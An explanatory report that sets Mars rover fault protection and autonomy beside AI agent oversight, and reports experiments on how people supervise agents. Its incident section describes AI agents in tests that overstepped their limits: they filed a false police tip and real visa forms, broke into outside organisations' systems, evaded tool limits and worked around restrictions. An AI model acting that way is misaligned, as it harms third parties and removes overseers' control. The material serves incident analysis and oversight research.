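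Sometimes the planners loosened a safeguard for one drive. The rover measures its progress by comparing features in successive pictures, a method called visual odometry that has succeeded 99.83 per cent of the time. Near the crater rim, it crossed 75 metres of ground with so few distinct features that the method failed 34 times, which halted two drives. For the third, planners switched off the usual response to a failure and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They did this because the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels through 20 metres without moving forward, and because the soil there had proved firm. People thus decided how much the failures detected by the software mattered on this ground.

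The team also kept decisions about which risks were worth taking for science. In March 2025 the engineers saw that a rock called Great Mountain was too uneven to meet their guidelines for the drill. The scientists badly wanted it, so the team went ahead, and the drill slipped before it could grind a usable patch. In July the scientists asked for a rock so small that it seemed likely to turn under the drill. The engineers debated whether this could damage the rover and concluded that it could only interrupt the work. Such a fault stops one activity, whereas in safe mode a spacecraft stops all its planned work, protects itself and waits for instructions. The rock did move, but only after the drill had gone deep enough for the instruments to study the result.

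Until recently, Perseverance also depended on people to tell it exactly where it was. Small errors in its estimated position build up as it drives, which limited its longest autonomous drive to 699.9 metres over three days, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*. In February 2026 the rover matched its pictures against an orbital map and corrected its position without help. The processor that does this has faulty memory, so engineers had the rover repeat the calculation and accept the answer only if two results agreed to within about 10 centimetres. On the first full use, one attempt failed and the next two agreed.

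### Choosing targets

Curiosity's scientists often had to wait for pictures from the end of a drive before they could pick a rock for the rover's laser instrument. JPL developed a program, AEGIS, to choose a first target in the meantime. It finds rocks in a picture taken after the drive, measures properties such as their size, shape and brightness, and ranks them against a profile the scientists have chosen. It then points the instrument at the best match. Versions of AEGIS have run on Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance.

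The scientists specify the kind of rock they want, and AEGIS selects the best match in view. This works well for collecting a measurement that would otherwise wait a sol or more. But scientists can only write a profile for things they already expect to be interesting, so a profile would not have led Curiosity back to the silica at Marias Pass.

PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, does something similar at a much smaller scale. It scans a patch of rock point by point and adjusts its data collection according to the composition it detects. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) reports 52 scans over more than 951 sols, and says this was apparently the first time a spacecraft on another planet had made decisions by analysing what something is made of. Earlier software had reacted only to images, for example by saving those from Spirit and Opportunity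 that contained dust devils.

### Choosing when to start

For Perseverance's first two and a half years, people on Earth fixed the time of each activity in advance. On 5 October 2023 the team began using On Board Planner, a program that adjusts the schedule during the sol. It accounts for current conditions and how long each activity really took (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*).

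If engineers allow an hour for a drive and the rover arrives after 40 minutes, under a fixed timetable it would wait 20 minutes with its computer running. The onboard scheduler can start the next activity early or put the rover to sleep to save power. People still decide the plan's activities and limits, but they no longer know exactly when each activity will happen.

This directly addresses the padding that Gaines and colleagues had found on Curiosity, and Gaines also co-wrote the 2026 account. Chien and colleagues report significantly less idle time, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10 per cent. The rover's terrain and scientific aims also changed after 2023, which makes it difficult to isolate the scheduler's effect. Still, the team has evidently found the scheduler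 dependable. Verma and colleagues write that by September 2024 it had been active for every drive, arm movement and sampling activity for almost a year.

Spirit's planners had to defend their timetable at a meeting. A team using an onboard scheduler has no final timetable to defend, so it has to be content with any schedule the software might produce within its limits.

### Can operators say what they want?

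A scheduler that rearranges people's work needs a description of what those people are trying to achieve. For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten mission operators about how they work out what they are trying to achieve. Nine worked at JPL. Four had worked only on Curiosity and six on both Curiosity and Perseverance, and seven were veterans of Mars missions. The researchers had about ten hours of recordings and kept a finding only if it appeared in more than three operators' experience.

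They sorted the quotations into three of the four groups that the 2024 study of Perseverance's planners later used. About 40 per cent concerned bridge building, 31 per cent efficiency and 28 per cent keeping colleagues informed. Seven of the ten people had coordinating jobs, so their focus on coordination was to be expected.

Scientists began a planning cycle with only a rough idea of what they wanted, because they did not yet know what the rover had found or how much power it would have. They worked out the rest by comparing possible plans with colleagues and hearing what the engineers could and could not do. One operator admitted, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication." The complete goal on these missions emerged from planning, whereas software researchers often assume that a user can state a complete goal at the start and that the difficulty lies in carrying it out.

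The researchers argue that onboard software makes this harder because operators know less about the state the rover will be in when it acts. Operators have to say what they would want in several possible situations, including some that will never arise.

The study did not measure whether operators trusted planning software, although its subtitle mentions "operational trust". The researchers suggest that people will trust a system more if it assesses risks accurately, explains them clearly and takes the wider mission into account. This is plausible, but it is based on interviews about working with other people, conducted two years before Perseverance's scheduler came into use. In a follow-up study, researchers could now ask the same operators when they accept the scheduler's choices, when they tighten its limits, and whether they are right to do so.

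### Two routes planned by Claude

AutoNav chooses a path between waypoints, but rover planners normally choose the waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL gave most of this task to Anthropic's Claude.

The engineers worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that one prompt was not enough, and that the engineers first supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model then analysed slope data and pictures from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and laid out a route in ten-metre segments. It then critiqued the draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL had created for Spirit and Opportunity.

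Engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use for Perseverance every day, checking more than 500,000 variables. NASA says this was to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. However many variables it checks, a simulation can only find hazards that its model of the ground contains.

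In the one correction Anthropic describes, rover drivers divided the route more finely along a narrow corridor because images from the rover showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly than the orbital images had. Anthropic calls the engineers' changes minor and says Claude had not seen the ground-level images. NASA, however, writes that the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because human planners also rely on the rover's own images. The inputs NASA then lists are all orbital, which supports Anthropic's version.

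Perseverance completed both drives, of 210 and 246 metres.

### Who decided what on 10 December

NASA announced that the AI had created a safe route "without the input of human route planners", but its annotated picture of the second drive, *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, gives a more complicated account.

People decided to make the drive and chose what information to give the model. Rover drivers set the first stretch of the route themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. They reviewed and adjusted the rest, and the engineers checked the commands before they went to Mars.

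Claude chose the waypoints beyond that first stretch. NASA's picture marks seven. The model ran on Earth before the drive began and had no part in steering.

The rover's own software, AutoNav, chose the path from one waypoint to the next, comparing options from moment to moment as it does on other drives. It had to stay within "keep-in zones", areas marked in advance. The actual track ran close to the planned one, though small differences show where AutoNav made its own choices.

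The two drives are good evidence that a general-purpose AI model can produce a usable rover route when engineers prepare its inputs and check its output, but much weaker evidence that it plans as well as a person. Nobody published a human plan for the same ground, and the simulation, the drivers and AutoNav could each have caught a serious error before it harmed the rover. The drives were also fairly ordinary for Perseverance, which had covered more than 219 metres in a sol 37 times by August 2025. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, at close to the rover's usual pace under AutoNav.

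Both accounts come from organisations with an interest in the result, since JPL led the demonstration and Anthropic sells the model. According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that the method will halve the time spent planning routes. Anthropic does not say whether the estimate includes the time needed to prepare the model's inputs and check its output.

JPL could use its years of past drives to test the estimate without risking the rover. It could have Claude and a rover planner plan the same routes from the same pictures, then have other planners correct both plans without knowing who made which. The hours spent and the number of corrections would show whether the model saves work or moves it from planning to checking.

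NASA does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive since December 2025. When Perseverance broke the distance record in October 2026, NASA JPL described its waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth".

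## Case reports of rovers and AI agents that went wrong

Engineers also let a rover decide when a fault requires it to stop, since it may have to act hours before anyone on Earth knows about the problem. Fault protection is the hardware and software that detect faults and respond to them.

### How a rover protects itself

Spirit and Opportunity ran on sunlight and had to recharge by day to survive the night. As Neilson (2005), who designed much of their fault protection, explains, the rovers therefore had to keep their temperature stable, balance their energy and contact Earth without help. The response to a serious fault went roughly like this:

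1. The software checked continuously for signs of trouble, such as a low battery or a program that had frozen.
2. When it found one, it dropped the activity in progress and, depending on the fault, restarted the computer or shut the rover down to save power.
3. It switched to a slow but dependable radio link, using an antenna that did not need pointing. The rover then sent about 10 bits per second, at which a sentence of 100 characters takes 80 seconds.
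4. It turned off most of the electronics overnight, and sunlight on the solar panels woke the rover in the morning.
5. It contacted Earth at a preset time and waited for instructions.

A rover in this waiting state is in safe mode. Spirit also had a circuit that disconnected the batteries before they ran flat, even if the software had failed.

### Spirit's restarts in January 2004

On its 18th sol, 21 January 2004, Spirit was about to brush a rock when its signal became patchy and then vanished, 14 minutes early. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, describes the next two weeks in detail. Reeves had led the work on the rover's software.

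The team first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Canberra, and did so again when two expected "beeps" (short signals that carry no data) did not arrive. Early in the Martian afternoon they commanded a beep and received it, which showed that the rover could still carry out commands. A second beep, included in the afternoon's commands, also arrived on time. But half an hour later, the team received no signal during a scheduled session.

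The team dropped the theory that Spirit could no longer point its main antenna after an orbiter also received no signal that afternoon. The rover communicates with orbiters through a different radio and an antenna that needs no pointing. By the end of the sol, the project had formed a special anomaly team to take over the investigation.

On sol 19 Spirit answered a command sent at the very slow rate reserved for faults, so the engineers knew that a fault response had run at some point since the previous afternoon, but not why. Data received on sol 20 showed that the computer had restarted many times. The electronics were too warm and the battery too low, as if Spirit had stayed awake all night. To check whether it could sleep, the team told it to shut down and, 50 minutes later, commanded a beep. Spirit replied, which it could not have done if it were asleep.

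The rover was sending live readings but nothing it had recorded earlier. It kept its recordings in flash memory, which holds data when the power is off, so the team mainly suspected the flash memory and the software that managed it. A damaged copy of the main software was an unlikely cause, because the computer loaded alternate copies as it restarted.

On sol 21 the engineers spent more than two and a half hours repeatedly sending a command to start Spirit's computer without its flash memory, which they called "crippled mode". The battery had run so low overnight that the protective circuit had disconnected it, and Spirit could not receive commands until sunlight powered it up. Once they had contact, the engineers ordered a 24-hour shutdown and then commanded another beep. This time Spirit did not respond, which meant the shutdown had worked. Regaining control had taken three sols, and Opportunity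 was due to land within 12 hours.

Rayl (2004), in *Mars Rover Spirit Upgraded from "Critical" to "Serious"*, reported that the team still had only a working hypothesis. Spaceflight Now's *Bogged down software could explain Spirit's ailment* quotes the project manager, Pete Theisinger, as saying that subteams were working on two other theories the team could not yet rule out. One involved the rover's motor controls.

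Every morning, engineers had to put Spirit back into crippled mode by hand, because the setting was lost whenever the power went off. They tried out explanations and commands on test equipment at JPL before sending anything to Mars. On sol 27 they deleted many files left over from the flight to Mars, and the computer started normally. Some of the remaining data were damaged, so on sol 32 they erased the flash memory in small pieces, with a check after each one that would stop the process if the main software had been damaged. Science resumed on sol 33.

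### Why the fault protection made things worse

Each time it started, Spirit's software built a map of its stored files and kept the map in the computer's working memory. Deleting a file did not remove its entry, so the map's size depended on the largest number of files each folder had ever held.

Two wrong settings made this flaw much more serious. One let the map take all the free working memory, and the other froze any program that requested more instead of refusing the request. A health check found the frozen program and restarted the computer, which rebuilt the map, ran out of memory and froze again. The frozen program also blocked other programs from accessing the files, so Spirit could neither send its recordings nor shut down for the night.

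The health check worked as intended, but each restart recreated the fault, so the rover kept repeating its emergency response without reaching a safe state. Operators could break the cycle because the command for crippled mode went through hardware and did not depend on the failing software. The rover's designers had taken the idea from Mars Pathfinder, and Reeves and Neilson write that without it the mission "may well have been lost".

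Some of the software's developers had known that the map could grow. They meant to watch memory use during testing and then choose the final settings, but they never finished this work. Data from one rehearsal before landing showed free memory running down, but nobody analysed them. Spirit had also been sending measurements of its free memory since launch, in a format that the team's usual tools did not display. The engineers looked at these measurements only after the failure.

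Reeves and Neilson mainly blame the rush to build the rovers in three years. NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly* (2004), its formal lessons-learned entry, gives the incorrect settings as the cause. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for the settings is stronger because engineers could trace their effects through the data. Reeves and Neilson admit that the wider causes are "much more subjective", and they were judging software and fault protection they had helped to design.

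The team began to track free memory on both rovers and made a rule to stop all science and engineering work if it fell to 800 kilobytes. An update in April 2004 made the software clear deleted files from the map and enter crippled mode automatically after repeated restarts. The engineers decided against the best solution, a fixed limit on the map's size, because testing it properly would have taken too much of the rovers' expected lives.

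### Stuck in soft soil, 2009

In Spirit's second crisis, the team had plenty of data and time, but no command that could solve the problem. The rover had driven backwards since 2006, dragging a dead front wheel. In April 2009, while engineers were investigating new restarts and memory lapses, its wheels broke through a crust into loose sand beside Home Plate, at a spot the scientists named Troy. Over several drives, pictures showed the wheels sinking while the rover barely moved. By early May the wheels were about half buried, and the team stopped driving.

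The rover project, managed by John Callas, ran the investigation itself. One worry was that Spirit's belly was resting on a rock, which would have taken weight off the wheels. The team looked under the rover with the microscope camera on its robotic arm. The pictures were blurred because the camera couldn't focus at that distance, but they showed a rock that might have been touching the belly.

At JPL, engineers filled a tilted sandbox with a powdery mixture of clay and diatomaceous earth, a soft deposit of fossil algae, to imitate the soil at Troy. They half buried a test rover in it and tried different ways of turning and steering the wheels. Mars has only 38 per cent of Earth's gravity, so a full-weight test rover sank too easily on Earth, and the engineers also used a lighter one. Neither rover could reproduce both Spirit's weight and its balance, and the team could not be sure how closely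 the mixture matched soil that nobody had handled.

Spirit started driving again on 17 November, about six months after stopping. The team had set such a strict limit on tilt that the software ended the first attempt almost immediately. Later drives barely moved the rover, and then a second wheel failed. In January 2010 the team tried driving backwards and made better progress, but winter was coming and the rover needed to tilt its panels towards the sun. On 26 January NASA announced that Spirit would stay where it was and work as a stationary laboratory. It last made contact on 22 March.

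The rehearsals let the team rule out some manoeuvres without risking the rover, but nobody can tell whether they improved Spirit's chances. The six months of preparation also delayed the first drive until closer to winter, although hasty driving might have buried the wheels completely.

### A false tip and twenty visa forms

On 18 July 2026, an AI agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out.

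The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to them. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives afterwards.

Two days after the notification, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that should have required permission or payment, and evaded limits on its tool for reading webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world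 impact".

One set of forms consisted of 20 visa applications that the agents filed on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the agents used the live site after their practice versions failed to load. The gap of about three months between the first application and the rest suggests that the people running the tests either missed the first one or did not remove its cause.

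Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. Fault protection, by contrast, is meant to make a rover halt and wait when it cannot finish a drive within its limits, even if the drive was going well and the limit turns out to be too strict. An agent can also stop and report the problem when a practice page does not load, but only if its training or the software around it makes stopping an acceptable result.

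### Tests that were connected to the internet

The more serious cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which evaluators ask a model to break into a simulated network. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had accessed servers of the AI company Hugging Face without authorization. This disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations.

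The people running these tests mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when the test was connected to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models, which is usual in such tests. A model that believed what it was told could have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise, so these break-ins are weaker evidence of a model ignoring a known limit than the visa forms are.

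Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company looked for such incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January.

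Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but no others as severe. Finding the known cases is a useful check on the method, but it does not show how many unknown cases the method would miss. Claude is also made by the company under investigation, and it might overlook the kinds of action similar models tend to take.

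The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found another set of cases in tests where Claude Mythos 5 was given a simulated network to attack and internet access was deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

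### Noticing, stopping and repairing

Spirit's team noticed a problem within minutes because they knew when each signal should begin and end, but the engineers took longer to understand it and spent hours blaming the weather. No one was waiting for a particular signal from the agent on the Philadelphia website. Because the form went through, the run could have looked like a success from the outside.

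Anthropic had a much fuller record than Spirit's engineers, who had to infer the rover's condition from whether it beeped. Anthropic could search transcripts of its agents' runs. But a record helps only if someone looks at the right part of it. Nobody examined Spirit's free-memory readings between launch and the failure, or the January transcript until August.

A machine is easier to stop if the means of stopping it do not depend on the part that has gone wrong. Crippled mode met this condition, and so does a system described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The system uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, to check for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This would work better against the break-ins than against the false tip, because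 the Philadelphia agent was supposed to be using real webpages. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic took a blunter measure against that kind of failure, cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Engineers could show that they had repaired Spirit because it started normally and stayed running, and they knew which mechanism they had changed. Anthropic says it is modifying Claude's training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". A change in likelihood is harder to confirm, because one clean run would prove little and testers would have to repeat many times the situations that led to the behaviour. Retraining a model also cannot undo what it has already done to someone else's website, whereas the 2004 fault endangered only the mission.

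### Which failures become case reports

The Spirit cases are well documented partly because the rovers were famous and NASA briefed the press during both crises. The 2004 fault also had a clear cause and was fixed, which makes it easier and more pleasant to write about. Thousands of small faults that engineers fixed during an ordinary shift left far fewer records.

All the agent cases here come from tests or a company's internal use, so they provide little evidence about failures among paying customers. Companies also decide much of what the public learns. Anthropic left out some details and the names of the organisations, because the organisations asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It has still published more than it had to, and a company that searches hard for failures and reports them can look worse than a company that doesn't look for them or report them.

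The UK institute's 9 out of 43 is a real proportion, but it covers only one model on a hacking task with its safeguards off. Dividing the four break-ins by the 481 million transcripts would give a tiny rate, but most of those runs probably never had a chance to reach an outside system.

Outside pressure may change which cases are published. Cross reports that a White House task force responded to the visa forms by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. If companies comply, the number of published incidents could rise sharply even if agents become safer.

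## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

Unlike a case report, an experiment can show how many people would catch the same mistake. Researchers can plant an error in an agent's work, show the work to dozens of people and count who notices.

### Editing the plan before the agent starts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people, recruited online, worked with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

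Editing the plan did not reliably improve the results. The agent completed 54 per cent of the tasks correctly when people could not change anything, 47 per cent when they could edit only the plan, and 56 per cent when they could edit the plan and correct the actions. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The averages combine tasks where letting people edit the plan helped with tasks where it hurt. For one task, the agent had to make two currency trades, but its plan put both into a single step, so it made only one. It never completed this task correctly when people could not edit the plan, and succeeded 10 to 13 per cent of the time when they could. For the alarm task, the original plan was correct, and participants' edits sometimes introduced errors. When people left the actions to the agent, its success rate was 95 per cent with the original plan and 75 per cent with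 plans they could edit.

Reviewing plans therefore helps when many plans are flawed and reviewers can see the flaws. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the study appeared. Today's agents presumably write fewer bad plans, so reviewers have less to fix and more chances to spoil a good plan. The remaining flaws may also be harder to see.

Participants were poor at telling which plans to trust. The plan for the currency task was certain to fail, yet 80 to 89 per cent of those who could not edit it said it could give a correct outcome. About as many trusted the flawed plan for the credit card task, but the agent usually succeeded at that task anyway. He and colleagues count this as misplaced trust because at least one step of the plan did not match the action the task required, so their overall figures somewhat understate how well people judged the plans. The currency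 task is better evidence of poor judgement because its plan looked orderly but could not work.

*Cocoa* (2024) describes a system in which a researcher and an agent write a plan together in a document and divide its steps between them. Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers used it on questions from their own projects, and also used an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, but did not rate its results as more useful. The study shows that people liked having more control, but it did not count errors, so it doesn't show whether they used that control to get better answers.

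### Stepping in while the agent works

In the Japan trip task, the plan was sound but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. It succeeded in 3 to 6 per cent of attempts when nobody supervised its actions, and in 22 or 23 per cent when participants approved each action. This was the clearest benefit of supervision that He and colleagues found, though more than three-quarters of the supervised attempts still failed. Supervising the actions made no reliable difference to success on the other five tasks.

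In the currency task, people who could only correct the agent's actions could not fix a plan with a missing step, because the interface did not let them add one once the agent had started. Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who took part in planning or execution also felt less confident about that stage than those who left it to the agent.

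*Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. It evaluates a Microsoft system in which people can edit an agent's plan, take over its browser and approve risky actions. On 162 difficult questions, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent when it could get help from a simulated user. This was another language model with access to information about each task, including a plan written by a person. When a stronger model without this information played the user, the success rate rose to 42.6 per cent. The result shows that an agent benefits from a helper who knows more than it does, but not how often real people would know more or notice when the agent needed them.

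People were more useful in an experiment on "dark patterns", the manipulative designs that websites use to push visitors into buying or agreeing to something. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. Some avoided a trick without recognising it. But watching the agent's written plan and its live browser at the same time narrowed their attention and tired them, and they felt less in control.

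### Finished work with a hidden mistake

Many users leave an agent to work and check the result afterwards. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this by giving 36 Python programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a defect that the check did not detect. The instructions warned participants that a passing check did not guarantee correct code.

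Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, such as running an example or asking the agent to look for mistakes. But many of these extra checks could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not understand what it meant.

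Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

A convincing account of the agent's work can mislead a reviewer too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of these, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer.

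In the second study, people judged finished answers with the help of different summaries of the agent's trace. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow, but an agent can take sensible steps and still make a mistake in one of them, such as reading the wrong price.

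For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, which is no meaningful improvement. They found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. With so few participants, this effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The researchers suspect the display's green check marks contributed to the higher confidence, because they appeared whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, even if it had not.

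### Why success makes people less careful

Researchers knew long before language models that people watch a reliable machine less closely, a tendency called automation complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this work to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine takes over the routine work, the person supervising it gets less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people also lose track of what the machine is doing and accept its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves.

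The programming experiment hints that a visible mistake makes people careful for only a very short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs repeating with a larger group.

### Approving one action at a time

An approval prompt usually shows only the agent's next action, which may look harmless without the steps before it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the file contains the individual invoice entries that the user wanted to keep private.

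*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every participant decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
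| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information, though each decision took about twice as long. The benefit of organising the same facts better is less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the last design reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the requests they should have refused.

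Users could instead make some decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. A second saw only the actions that an AI model picked out for review. The third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

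People asked to approve each action blocked 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, those with the AI filter blocked 54 per cent, and those with standing rules blocked 40 per cent. The last group had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

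The groups are not fully comparable, because Yan assigned people at random at first but later put all new recruits in the rules group. Some approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. These caveats do less to explain the result for the AI filter. It flagged all seven unrequested actions for review, and people still approved 46 per cent of them.

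A program can also block an action without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues let the monitoring software behind their best prompt do this, the share of runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The software worked from a written policy, however, and such a program cannot enforce an instruction that nobody has written down.

### Would a second person help?

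In all of these experiments, each agent had one human supervisor. Experiments in which two or more people oversee the same agent seem to be very rare, so it is not yet known whether a second reviewer would catch more errors or whether each reviewer would rely on the other to find them.

Participants in the programming experiment fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects. If two such people checked the code separately, and one person's miss made the other's no more likely, together they would catch about 63 per cent. But if each caught half as many defects because a colleague was also checking, the pair would catch about 36 per cent, slightly fewer than one person working alone.

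The first estimate is also too optimistic, because people tend to miss the same things. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest, so two people working separately would catch about 94 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. For the hardest defects, a team would gain more from someone who knew where to look than from a second person.

AI reviewers show a similar pattern. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were deletions of information from a paper. The study did not count false alarms, which someone would have to sort through when combining several reviewers' findings. The systems also worked separately, so none could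 rely on another to find the errors.

People sometimes put in less effort when they share responsibility with others, which psychologists call social loafing. Limited evidence suggests that a human partner encourages this more than an AI partner does. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people rated their own responsibility in a bank-loan task involving discrimination. Those working with an AI gave themselves an average of 48 points out of 100, and those working with another person gave themselves 41. The difference is small and self-reported, and it may not affect how carefully people check the work.

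*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) comes closer to shared supervision because it put two people in a discussion with one AI system. The way the interface presented the AI affected how much loafing one partner reported, but made no significant difference for the other. However, the pairs were discussing a choice with the AI, not checking its work for errors.

Teams made up only of AI agents also seem to lose track of who is responsible. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that a single agent scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than a team of agents. Most of the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it. Naming one agent as safety lead made the team behave like a single agent, but giving the team a safety document did not. People may respond differently, but it would be easy to test whether naming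 one person as responsible has the same effect on human teams.

A useful experiment would compare one reviewer, two reviewers who record their verdicts separately, and two who can see each other's verdicts. If the separate pair caught more errors than the other pair, a likely reason would be that reviewers rely on a colleague's verdict when they can see it. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, as well as working hours, since two reviewers cost twice as much as one.

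### An hour in the laboratory and years on a team

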